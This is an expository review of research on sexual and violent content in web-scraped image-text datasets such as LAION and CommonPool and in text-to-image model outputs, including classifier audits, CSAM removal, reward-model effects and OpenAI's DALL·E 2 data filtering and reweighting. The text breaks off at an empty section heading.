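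Stable Diffusion 2's developers also used the score to filter their training data. But none of the score's five classes concerns violence, so a high score does not indicate whether a sexual picture is also violent.

Schuhmann and colleagues used a second classifier, Q16, to detect violence and other offensive content. It also works from CLIP's numbers, and is named after question 16 on a standard form for documenting datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. The LAION-5B pictures it tagged often had captions that mentioned weapons, murder, terror, slavery or racism. It could also tag Halloween costumes, zombies and scenes from films or games. The team presented these themes as a word cloud, without percentages.

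With both tags for every picture, a researcher could fill in a two-by-two table like the one for the invented collection of 1,000 images. LAION's search page let users switch each tag on or off separately, but neither Schuhmann and colleagues nor the later audits described here report how many pictures carry both. The published record for each pair includes an NSFW score but no Q16 score, so a researcher would have to run Q16 again to make the table.

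Such a table could also mislead, because Q16 tags pornography as well as violence. Suppose it tagged all 50 violent images in the invented collection and half of the 80 sexual images without violence. Sixty of the 100 sexual images would then carry both tags, and a careless reader would conclude that 60% of sexual images were violent, when only 20% were. A usable count needs a classifier that tags violence but not sex. In 2026, researchers who trained a model on seven mixtures of safe and unsafe data also ran classifiers on real web images.

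### The Hate Content Rate

Developers often argue that a large enough dataset makes up for the bad examples in it. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, to test whether captions get better or worse with dataset size. They drew 100,000 captions from each file in the two datasets, 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en.

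An open-source program called pysentimiento gave each caption three probabilities: that it was hateful, that it targeted a particular person or group, and that it was aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen threshold:

Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions scoring above the threshold) / (all captions in the sample)

The main version counts a caption if any of its three scores exceeds 0.5. By that measure, the rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The latter is about 8 million captions among the dataset's 2.3 billion pairs.

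The rate for the larger dataset is about 15% higher than the rate for the smaller one, an increase of 46 captions in 100,000. The paper's abstract describes this as a rise of "nearly 12%". That figure comes from a deliberately cautious comparison between the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for the larger dataset (0.341%) and the top of the interval for the smaller one (0.304%), which gives 12.26%.

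The samples are so large that chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but it is less clear that dataset size caused it. LAION accepted looser matches between picture and caption for the larger dataset, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible cause. They also suspect that the larger crawl drew on worse parts of the web. Because the two datasets differ in several ways, comparing them can't establish which difference mattered. A better test would compare random subsets of different sizes from one crawl, all filtered in the same way.

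The rate is also a weak measure of violence. The program was trained to detect misogyny and racism, so it may count a degrading pornographic caption as hateful and miss a neutral news caption about a killing. Of the three scores, aggression comes closest to measuring violence, and it flagged the fewest captions, no more than about 0.04% in the larger dataset and 0.03% in the smaller, whatever the threshold. The datasets also differed least in aggression, by 0.87 standard deviations when the team compared the files one by one, against 2.64 for hatefulness. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how well the program handles different varieties of English.

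### Sexual pictures and hostile captions

The same audit compared the caption scores with LAION's NSFW score for the picture. This comparison is the closest any of these audits comes to measuring sex and violence together, although it sets a score for text against a score for a picture. The table totals the team's figures for captions that scored above 0.5.

| Caption classed as | Pictures with an NSFW score of 0.5 or more | All other pictures |
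|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful | 6.25% | 0.24% |
| Targeted | 2.71% | 0.03% |
| Aggressive | 0.22% | under 0.01% |

Hateful captions were 26 times as common on images flagged as NSFW as on unflagged images, and aggressive captions were at least 20 times as common. If 3% of images are flagged, aggressive captions are between 13 and 33 times as common on flagged images as on images overall, so the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the flag and aggressive captions is clearly positive.

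Birhane and colleagues describe the link as slight because the correlation between the NSFW score and the aggression score was only 0.076. For hatefulness, it was 0.227. Aggressive captions do cluster on sexual pictures, but they are so rare that more than 99.7% of sexual pictures have none. A correlation stays low when one of the two things is very rare, even if it is heavily concentrated in one group.

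The ratio may be too high, because a program that detects hostile language could mistake crude sexual words for aggression. The 0.22% is probably far too low as an estimate of violence in the pictures, since most of the aggressive videos in Shor and Liu's sample had titles that did not suggest aggression. The audit's appendix also gives 0.501 as the lowest hatefulness score among flagged pictures, while its main table puts 91% of them at 0.25 or below. This may be because the appendix covers only captions already classed as hateful, but the exact ratios remain provisional until someone reruns the comparison.

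Filtering by picture alone leaves many harmful captions in place because unflagged pictures far outnumber flagged ones. Suppose 3,000 of 100,000 pairs have flagged pictures. At the rates in the table, those 3,000 pairs include about 188 hateful captions, and the other 97,000 include about 233. Deleting every flagged pair would remove 45% of the hateful captions.

Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures. A model trained on such pairs could learn to connect those words with ordinary photographs of women. The reverse, a violent sexual picture with a bland caption, is at least as likely. Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both picture and text. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores, so that someone building a tool for children's stories can set a stricter threshold than someone generating stock photographs.

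### Child abuse material and the 2024 re-release

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services. He relied partly on hashes, short codes computed from a file that let investigators recognise known material without opening it. According to 404 Media, the study found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

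LAION (2023) responded that its datasets contain only links to pictures on the public web and that it had developed its own filters. It nevertheless withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M while it reviewed them.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. The Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which keep records of known abuse material, together supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied additional ones. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed for its own dataset in 2023 and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. The lists produced 1,129, 18 and 1,714 matches, which total more than 2,236, so some links must have matched more than one list.

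LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. That is reasonable for material the partner organisations had already recorded, but not for all such material in the dataset, because hash lists can only identify pictures that somebody has already found. LAION also concluded that automatic filters alone cannot reliably keep this material out of web-scale datasets, and advised other developers to work with organisations that hold such lists.

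These figures prove that the material was present, but they are almost no use for estimating how often sex and violence occur together. The 1,008 validated links made up only about one in every 5.8 million pairs, though possessing even one such picture is a crime in many countries. The count also covers a single legal category, which excludes most images of sexual violence against adults.

Re-LAION-5B comes in two versions, which differ mainly in how much other sexual material they keep. The "research" version drops pairs with an NSFW score above 0.95 if their text also matches a list of suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million pairs, or 1.1%. The "research-safe" version lowers the threshold to 0.45, which LAION chose by looking at samples. This removed about 176 million pairs, or 3.0%.

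LAION did not describe a separate filter for violence in either version. The "research-safe" version should therefore lose most sexual pictures, including violent ones, but keep most other violent pictures. An audit of how much violent material is sexual would get very different results from the two versions. The change does not affect models already trained on the old version.

### Whom the CLIP filter leaves out

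CLIP filtering, like safety filtering, makes a finished dataset differ from the web, because it changes who appears in the data. Hong and colleagues measured this in a sample of 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool by comparing the 30% with the highest CLIP scores to the whole sample.

Pairs whose captions mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter much less often than pairs whose captions mentioned other groups. Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time, compared with an average of 30%, and pairs from Western countries' websites passed more often than those from other websites. The team also ran Amazon's face-recognition software on 100,000 pictures and analysed about 11,000 that showed a single face. There were 42% more pictures of men than of women before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Pictures of older women and younger men passed less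 often than pictures of the opposite sex at the same age.

Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because groups that were already scarce became scarcer. The labels are guesses by software, and the filter's results may not depend on the people shown. Images from websites with careful captions will score well on any test of how closely text fits a picture, regardless of who is pictured. Captions that mention lesbians or gay men may also come more often from pornographic pages with poor captions, though the audit did not test this.

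Captions with words for Asian or Latino people passed the filter more often when they also mentioned women than when they mentioned men, while captions with "European" passed more often when they mentioned men. Shor and Golriz found the highest rates of visible aggression in pornography featuring Asian and Latina women. If the filter also passes sexual pictures of these groups more often, it could raise the share of aggressive material in the finished dataset. Nobody has checked whether it does, and the caption counts include every kind of picture, from portraits to advertisements.

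The CLIP filter has a clearer effect on what a caption search will find. Among the 4,104 pairs from websites in the NSFW category, the team found 211 with sexually explicit English text, although the makers of CommonPool had already run a filter meant to remove such text. Only 11 of those 211 passed the CLIP filter, compared with about a quarter of all pairs from the same sites. More than a thousand pairs from these sites remained, but the share with explicit text fell from 5% to 1%, so a word search of the finished dataset would miss nearly all of the remaining pairs. The team read the captions but did not open the pictures, so some may be harmless.

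From those 11 pairs, Hong and colleagues estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 pairs with explicit text would survive in the full collection of 12.8 billion. That range is too narrow for a count of 11, and ordinary sampling error would widen it to about 180,000 to 630,000. The audit did not count violence separately, so it gives no figure for sex and violence together.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent audit, by Girrbach and colleagues, covers all of LAION-400M that was still online in 2022. They trained software to find the people in each picture and label their apparent gender and ethnicity. The software labeled nearly 200 million people in 107.5 million pictures. They then looked at pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime.

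The share of men in those pictures was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people who appeared Middle Eastern was 206% higher, and the share who appeared Black was 51% higher. The shares of people who appeared white or East Asian were each 22% lower. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for pictures of women.

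In heterosexual pornography, the targets of aggression are nearly always women. The crime words in LAION-400M mostly accompany men, which suggests they pick out a different kind of violence, such as arrests, wars and assaults in the news. A researcher who used a list of such words to look for violence in sexual pictures would probably find few examples, and could wrongly conclude that the pictures contain little violence.

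The team also had a model write a new description of each person and searched the descriptions for themes linked to each group. Weapons and assault were among the main themes for some groups of men, while none of the main themes for women were violent. This is weak evidence that violence against women is rare in the dataset, because the model may have left violence and sex out of its descriptions, which were mostly positive in tone and seldom mentioned crime.

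Girrbach and colleagues did not measure sexual content. They point to a 2024 study by Díaz and colleagues that examined how often words for queer identities occur with sexualised content in LAION-400M. Researchers could use the same approach for words about violence.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines personal data in CommonPool. *MONET* (2026) describes a new training dataset built partly from LAION-2B-en, and gives some idea of how much sexual material a modern filter still finds. The team first removed 1.29 million pictures by keeping only the LAION pairs that remained in the "research-safe" version of Re-LAION. It then ran three NSFW detectors over all the remaining pictures, including those from other sources, and deleted any that at least one detector flagged. This removed another 1.19 million, about 1% of the pool, and left 118.6 million.

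The second figure could reflect unsafe pictures that LAION's score had missed, unsafe pictures from the other sources, or safe pictures flagged by mistake. Deleting a picture when any one of the three detectors flags it catches more unsafe material, but also deletes every safe picture that any of them wrongly flags. Finally, the team looked at the 100 pictures most similar to a small set of known NSFW examples and found nothing harmful. This is reassuring about pictures that resemble the examples, but a violent picture with little nudity might not resemble them. Both totals cover NSFW material in general, with no separate figure for violence.

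It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the image models now in use. Even the first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained heavily on LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of LAION-5B made up of images that another model predicted people would find attractive. That subset could contain more or less sexual material than the full dataset. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the model used to select the images, notes that developers have since become wary of disclosing their training data, which makes it hard to tell how much today's models still depend on LAION.

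## Tests of what models learn from paired concepts

Birhane and colleagues found that aggressive captions cluster on sexual images in LAION's data, but only tests of a trained model can show whether it links sex with violence. The most precise of these tests use everyday objects. Others measure how often models sexualise people without being asked, and compare the rates by gender or wording rather than by violence. An experiment from October 2026 rated the same images for both sexual and violent content, but its prompts make the results hard to interpret.

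### Recognising common and rare pairs

Qu and Xie tested whether CLIP recognises an object less well when it appears with something that rarely appears with it in training captions. They ranked pairs by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would by chance, given how common each word is. A simple count of pairs would not have isolated the effect of the pairing, because many rare pairs contain a rare word, and CLIP does worse on rare things anyway.

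Researchers chose 200,000 pairs of words from LAION-400M's captions, including some that never appeared in the same caption. One word in each pair named a category in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the other named something else that a picture can show. For each pair, a language model wrote a caption containing both words, and an image generator called Flux.1-dev produced a picture from it. The researchers then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M picked the right ImageNet label for the picture.

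CLIP's accuracy rose steadily with PMI. The correlation was 0.97, and accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. The correlation measures how regular the trend is, not how large. It must be based on average accuracy over groups of images, because CLIP is either right or wrong on any single image. If PMI followed a bell curve and accuracy rose in a straight line, a 14-point gap would mean a correlation of only about 0.07 across single images. How often two words occur together therefore affects recognition, but only weakly predicts whether CLIP will get a particular image right.

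Flux might draw unusual pairs badly, which could cause some of CLIP's errors in this test. A second test avoided this problem for the main object by using real photographs from ImageNet. Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object at a random spot on each photograph, covering no more than a tenth of it. CLIP's accuracy in naming the main object still rose with the PMI of the pair, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

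Across four CLIP models, the gap on the generated pictures shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. Extra training on photographs with pasted objects cut the gap on new photographs of that kind from 10 points to 1, but made almost no difference on the generated pictures. CLIP had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

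Qu and Xie found that Flux generated realistic images even of rare pairs. CLIP's difficulty in recognising a combination is therefore not evidence that an image generator can't produce it. However, the pairs were rare in LAION-400M and may have been more common in Flux's training data.

Neither test involved sex or violence. If the results apply to them too, CLIP should recognise violence in sexual pictures slightly better than it would if captions seldom mentioned sex and violence together. But if captions omit the violence, as most titles of aggressive pornographic videos do, CLIP would learn to match violent sexual pictures with ordinary sexual words.

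CLIP can also recognise combinations that were missing from its training data. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected photographs from two standard collections. The objects in each photograph had all appeared in a given model's training data, but never all together. CLIP had to include the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, among its ten best guesses. It found photographs about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones, and captions almost as well. The best predictor of its success was how often the objects had appeared in training, averaged so that one rare object could pull the score down.

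The two studies differ less than they seem to, because both results fit a model that can combine concepts but does so less reliably when the pair is unusual. Wiedemer's team used photographs of things that people do photograph together, and gave CLIP ten guesses. Qu and Xie included much odder pairs and found a moderate loss of accuracy for the most extreme ones. Neither study settles how CLIP handles violence, in part because Wiedemer's team tested only physical objects. Hitting and choking are actions, which are harder to label automatically.

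Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses CLIP to process them. On questions where the right answer was "yes", LLaVA answered "yes" more often when the words in the question had a higher PMI (r = 0.77). If auditors used such a model to count sexual pictures that contain violence, their count might therefore partly reflect how often the words occur together in captions.

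### Sexualised images that nobody requested

*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested nine CLIP models for a bias that psychologists have studied in people. Sexual objectification means treating a person as a body or a set of body parts, and people attribute fewer emotions to someone they see that way. The researchers used research photographs in which ten women showed the same expressions fully clothed and partly clothed. They measured how closely each photograph matched phrases with an emotion word, compared with the same phrases without it.

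In seven of the nine models, words for anger matched images of the fully clothed women significantly better than images of the partly clothed ones. Words for sadness did so in five models, but there was little consistent difference for happiness. The model trained on LAION-400M had the largest effects for anger, at 1.37 standard deviations for strong expressions and 1.24 for faint ones, where anything above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

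Anger is the closest this study comes to violence, and the result does not support the idea that CLIP links undressed women with hostility. But the anger is the woman's own, which is different from violence against her. The finding is more useful as a warning about detection, because a captioning program built on CLIP used emotion words less than half as often for the partly clothed women, and similar software might also overlook anger or distress in a sexual picture. The team could not run the same test on men because no comparable set of photographs existed.

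A further test looked for a link between sexual content and gender, using ordinary photographs of 20 women and 20 men at work in each of three fields. CLIP matched the photographs of women more closely than those of men with phrases about sex, relative to phrases about their profession. The difference was significant in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science.

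The team then gave two image generators prompts that specified only an age and a gender, and produced 100 images for each. The table shows how many of the images of 18-year-olds from one generator, VQGAN-CLIP, counted as sexualised.

| Who judged the images | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automatic classifier | 47% | 3% |
| First researcher | 75% | 9% |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% |

The classifier flagged 42% of Stable Diffusion's images for the same female prompt. The team also ran prompts for younger ages, and automatic counts showed a similar gap between the sexes. Nobody viewed those images.

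The classifier missed many images that both researchers considered sexualised, partly because the researchers used a broader definition. Sexualised images were about 16 times as common for women as for men by the classifier's count, but seven or eight times as common by the researchers' counts. A study that relies on one classifier can therefore understate how common sexualised output is and overstate the difference between women and men.

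VQGAN-CLIP also provides evidence that CLIP itself can be a cause. The system's image generator was trained on ImageNet photographs without captions. CLIP scores how well each picture fits the prompt, and the system changes the picture to raise the score. Since the generator was trained without text, any link between the words in the prompt and sexual imagery had to come through CLIP. A developer who removed sexual pictures from a generator's training data but kept a CLIP model trained on unfiltered web pages could therefore leave some of the link in place.

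It is uncertain how much of this applies to Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder but not its image encoder. Stable Diffusion's own training on LAION images could equally well explain its 42% result, and Wolfe and colleagues did not separate the two possible causes. Doing so would require training the same generator twice, once with CLIP's text encoder and once with a text encoder trained without web images.

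#### Unflattering descriptions

Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, studied how image models depict beauty and ugliness. They described men, women and non-binary people with traits that a language model had sorted into positive, neutral and negative. The negative traits were mostly unflattering physical features. Two image models produced 5,984 pictures, some from these descriptions and some from longer versions that a language model wrote.

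Sixty women and non-binary people living in the United Kingdom rated 1,200 of the pictures on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Three people rated each picture, and agreement between raters was moderate. About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale. The paper's abstract calls this explicit content, which is too strong, because the question covered anything sexualised as well as nudity.

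The team concludes that negative descriptions drew higher NSFW ratings regardless of gender. It bases this on comparisons with neutral descriptions of women, which it reports had unusually low ratings. Negative descriptions of women and of men were each rated about half a point higher than these on the six-point scale. Positive descriptions of men were rated 0.62 points higher, so by the team's own figures, negative wording was not the only kind that raised the ratings.

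The direction of these differences is also in some doubt. The team calculated them with a function from the statistics package statsmodels, which subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If the printed table follows that order, neutral descriptions of women received higher NSFW ratings than negative ones, the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Several results that surprised the team would also reverse, such as positively described women looking more exaggeratedly ugly. The team may have changed the signs before printing the table, and comparing each group's average rating would show whether they did. Until then, the finding about negative wording is weak evidence.

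Another result, which does not depend on those signs, is that the study's two models, F-Lite and Stable Diffusion 3.5, did not differ significantly in their NSFW ratings, even though F-Lite had learned from 80 million images labelled safe for work. Dinkar and colleagues could not check the labels' accuracy, so some suggestive pictures may have been labelled safe. The result is a reason to doubt that training on images labelled safe guarantees safe output. It does not extend to violence, which the raters were not asked about.

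### Reward models as a cause

Developers often adjust an image model after its main training to produce pictures people prefer. To do this at scale, they use reward models, which give each picture a score meant to reflect its quality or fit to the prompt. Many reward models learn from people's choices between generated pictures. If those choices favour sexualised pictures, the adjustment could sexualise a model's output even if its original training data contained nothing sexual.

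Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens when a system tries to raise these scores. They wrote prompts for full-body photographs of men and women of six ethnic groups, many doing something ordinary with an everyday object. The possible combinations come to 504 prompts. Three image models each made a picture from random noise, and software then altered the noise over 100 steps to raise the picture's score from a reward model, while the image model and the prompt stayed the same.

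PickScore, a widely used reward model, had the largest effect. Raising its score increased the share of pictures classed as NSFW by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men across the three image models. The rate rose by 25 points with one image model. Bare skin as a share of the visible body also increased, by 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

The team changed only the noise, and only to raise the score, so the experiment gives good evidence that the score itself caused the shift. The main weakness is the measurement. A single classifier judged the pictures, with no human raters, and the team counted every class above "neutral" as NSFW, including "low". The classifier might react more strongly to bare skin on women than on men. The separate measure of skin makes it less likely that such an error explains the whole difference, but bare skin is not always sexual.

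PickScore was trained on a dataset from a website where anonymous users typed prompts and chose between the resulting pictures. An earlier audit had found child sexual abuse material in that dataset, so its sexual content is a plausible source of the bias. But Abdel Magid and colleagues did not retrain PickScore without the sexual pictures to test this, and biased choices by users could also have caused the bias.

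Another score they tested comes from LAION's aesthetic predictor, the kind of model LAION used to select attractive images for Stable Diffusion's training. With one of the three image models, raising this score also increased the NSFW rate more for women than for men. A preference for sexualised pictures of women could therefore enter both when developers select training images and when they adjust the finished model. Selecting existing pictures by their score is less extreme than altering a picture 100 times to raise it, so the effect on a dataset could be much smaller.

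The experiment did not train any image model on the reward scores, so it shows how raising a score changes pictures, but not how a released product behaves. It also did not measure violence. The same method could test whether raising a score makes pictures more violent, and whether this happens more often when the pictures are also sexual.

### Sexual content from violent prompts, and the reverse

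In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) rated the same generated pictures for both sexual content and violence. They started with captions of news photographs and used a language model to rewrite them as prompts for five kinds of harmful content. Five image models then generated pictures from both the original and the rewritten captions.

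Eight people rated 1,500 of the pictures, 250 for each kind of prompt, and each picture received at least four ratings. They agreed closely on both sexual content and violence, with a kappa of 0.85 for each. The table counts both mild and serious cases, and the rates are for the models' output before any separate safety filter.

| Type of prompt | Pictures with sexual content | Pictures with violence |
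|---|---:|---:|
| Original news caption | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gore | 7.6% | 89.2% |
| Sexual | 47.6% | 16.8% |
| Self-harm | 5.6% | 71.9% |

Gore prompts produced sexual content in 19 of 250 pictures, compared with 2 of 250 for the original captions. Sexual prompts produced violence in 42, compared with 1. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The prompts themselves offer a simpler explanation than an association between sex and violence in the models, though such an association would be expected to produce the same pattern.

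The language model wrote crudely for every kind of harm, so some gore prompts may have contained sexual words and some sexual prompts violent ones. At least one of the team's printed examples of stereotype prompts has sexual content. When an image model follows a prompt that mixes the two, the picture shows only that the model can depict what it is asked for, not that it adds sex to violence unasked. The crude writing also makes the original captions a poor comparison, because they differ from the gore prompts in tone as well as in violence.

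The other kinds of harmful prompt give a rough check on whether violence itself leads to sexual content. If it does, gore prompts should produce more sexual content than prompts that are not mainly about violence. Prompts for harmful stereotypes produced it in 11.2% of pictures, more than gore prompts did, although with samples this small the difference could be chance. Hate speech prompts produced it in only 0.4%, so crude wording does not always lead to sexual pictures. The sexual content seems to depend on what each kind of prompt typically described. Coding a sample of the prompts by hand for sexual and violent words would show how much.

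Of the 19 pictures with sexual content from gore prompts, 11 were mild. Some of these may show injured bodies without much clothing, which one rater could call sexual and another only graphic. Two of the five image models were community versions that their makers advertised as able to produce sexual material. Their extra training may also have caused some of the sexual content, and including them makes the 7.6% rate a poor estimate for a standard model.

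The percentages also don't show how many pictures were both sexual and violent. Sexual prompts produced 119 pictures with sexual content and 42 with violence. Anywhere from none to all of the 42 could be among the 119, so the share of sexual pictures that were violent could be anything from zero to 35%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues rated every picture for both, so they could calculate the exact figure.

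Human raters were important here because the automatic moderation tools the team tested seldom raised false alarms but missed much of the harmful content. If a tool detects violence less easily in sexual scenes than in news-like ones, or nudity less easily in pictures with blood, it will undercount pictures that contain both and could miss a real association.

A better experiment would use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention violence, with no sexual words in either. People who had not seen the prompts would rate the images for sexual content. A second set of pairs, differing only in sexual content, would test whether sexual prompts lead to more violent images. Running both sets on a model before and after post-training would show whether reward models had strengthened any link. Repeating them with a different text encoder would test CLIP's contribution.

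Such an experiment would need many more pictures than the 2026 study, which had 250 for each kind of prompt. If neutral prompts produced sexual content 1% of the time and violent prompts produced it 2% of the time, researchers would need about 2,300 pictures for each kind of prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

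## OpenAI's filtering and reweighting of DALL·E 2's training data

In 2022 OpenAI tried to keep its image generator DALL·E 2 from producing sexual and violent pictures by removing such pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images it had collected from the internet for training. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), an OpenAI post by Alex Nichol, describes one filter for graphic violence, another for sexual content, and a way of weighting the remaining pictures to correct a bias the filters had introduced. DALL·E 2 is long out of date, but OpenAI has published much less about how it filters data for its newer image models.

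OpenAI treated sex and violence as separate problems. Either filter could remove a picture that showed both. OpenAI ran both classifiers over the whole dataset but did not report how many pictures triggered both.

### How the filters worked

OpenAI trained an image classifier for each category, using a method it had developed for GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model. The team specified what belonged in the category and gathered a few hundred images that did and did not fit. It then used active learning, in which software selects the unlabelled images that would help the classifier most, and people label them.

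The team chose images for labelling in two ways. The first was meant to reduce false alarms. The team set the classifier's threshold to flag nearly every sexual or violent image, along with many harmless ones, and people labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, so the labels trained the classifier not to flag similar images, and the labellers saw fewer disturbing pictures.

That method cannot find images that the classifier misses. To find those, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data and tested each version on the rest. This revealed which sexual or violent images the classifier tended to miss. Software then searched the unlabelled data for similar-looking images, and people labelled those too.

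This search starts from known examples, so it may not find kinds of violence that nobody included at the start. A filter for "graphic violence" could therefore miss the spanking and choking common in pornography, which the sexual filter would have to catch.

In the final pass over the dataset, OpenAI set the thresholds to favour recall over precision, so the filters would catch more unwanted images but also remove more acceptable ones. It reasoned that developers can always train a model on more data later, but making a model forget what it has learned is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy, so the unwanted images that the filters caught made up less than 2.5% of the data.

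OpenAI gave no figure for recall. Estimating it would require checking a random sample of the images the filters kept, and the sample would have to be large because unwanted images should be rare among them. Even a very good filter can miss many unwanted images in a dataset of this size. If 1% of 400 million images were unwanted and the filters caught 99% of them, 40,000 would remain.

### The test with two GLIDE models

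To check the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. When people asked for explicit or graphic content, the model trained on filtered data generally produced less of it.

The comparison is well designed because only the training data differed between the models. But OpenAI didn't publish the rates, the number of prompts or who judged the pictures. A press report, The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer*, calls the reduction significant, but OpenAI's post contains no data showing its size.

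The test used prompts for explicit or graphic content, so it does not show whether either model added violence to sexual images when the prompt did not call for it. OpenAI warned that a model trained on unfiltered data might produce explicit or graphic images from innocent prompts, but it did not report comparing the two models on such prompts.

The comparison cannot separate the filters' effects either, because the filtered data lacked the images caught by both. If the filtered model produced less sexual violence, the cause could have been the loss of sexual images, violent images, or images that were both.

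### Fewer women in the filtered data

The filters had a side effect OpenAI had not expected. When asked for a picture of a CEO, the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

The filters used only the images, but OpenAI could count words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women than of men. The classifiers may also have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women more readily than similar pictures of men.

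A better classifier would fix only the second of these causes. OpenAI did not measure how much each contributed. Most of the removed pictures were harmless, so classifier bias could have had a large effect. Checking a random sample of removed pictures by hand and comparing the share of false alarms for men and women would help show the size of that effect.

The change in captions looks too small to explain the CEO pictures by itself. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the women in business pictures than in the data as a whole, or the model's sampling settings may have exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI did not report how many CEO pictures it looked at.

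Combining the two filters may hide part of the sexual filter's effect. In LAION-400M, captions with crime words mostly accompany pictures of men. If OpenAI's data was similar, the violence filter may have removed more men than women, partly offsetting the sexual filter. Word counts for each filter would have shown whether this happened.

### Weighting the remaining images

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining images count more in training. In its post, OpenAI gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If filters remove 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, the remaining data is one third dogs and two thirds cats. Doubling the training error on each dog picture has the same effect as including the picture twice, which restores the balance.

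For real data, OpenAI did not want to choose the categories by hand. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets, and had it estimate which dataset each image came from. An image of a kind that the filters often removed is more likely to have come from the unfiltered data. The weight for each image is:

w(image) = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

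If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

Because the classifier sees equal numbers from both datasets, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to how common that kind of image is in the unfiltered data, divided by how common it is in the filtered data. Multiplying the filtered share by an exact weight therefore gives back the original share:

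P_filtered(image) × P_unfiltered(image) / P_filtered(image) = P_unfiltered(image)

In the cat-and-dog example, the weights are 1.5 for dogs and 0.75 for cats, so a dog picture again counts twice as much as a cat picture.

Exact weights would restore the original mix, including every association in it. If, before filtering, sex and violence appeared together four times as often as chance would predict, they would do so again in the weighted data. The weights could not restore any kind of picture that the filters removed completely, because no examples would remain to weight.

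Restoring the original mix suits OpenAI's stated aim for gender, which was to keep filtering from making the model more biased. But restoring the original mix of sexual and violent content would undo the filtering, so OpenAI deliberately made the weighting classifier weak. It used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that a small CLIP model produces for an image. This was meant to let the classifier recognise broad categories without learning the filters' exact rule.

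The team then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights. The model's output came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples where the team had noticed bias, though OpenAI again gave no counts. The team also repeated the caption count, weighting each caption by its image's weight. The earlier drops of 14% and 6% became a 1% drop and a 1% rise.

When OpenAI's post gives this result, it attributes the earlier 14% drop to "man" and the 6% drop to "woman", the reverse of what it had said before. The Decoder's report lists "woman" first, which fits the post's earlier figures. If that order is correct, "woman" ended 1% below its original frequency and "man" 1% above, and the gap between the two changes shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

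OpenAI did not report whether the reweighted model produced more explicit or graphic pictures. That would be worth testing, because a sexual picture that the filters missed may closely resemble the ones they removed. Even a weak classifier could give it a high weight, and the model would then learn more from the pictures that the filters should have caught.

OpenAI also removed near-duplicates to stop the model from reproducing its training images. This removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the filters did. It also reweighted the data, because an image with a hundred near-identical copies then counts once. If websites copy sexual images more than other images, removing duplicates would lower the sexual share of the data. OpenAI did not report any effect of this step on sexual or violent content.

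### How an imperfect filter changes the overlap

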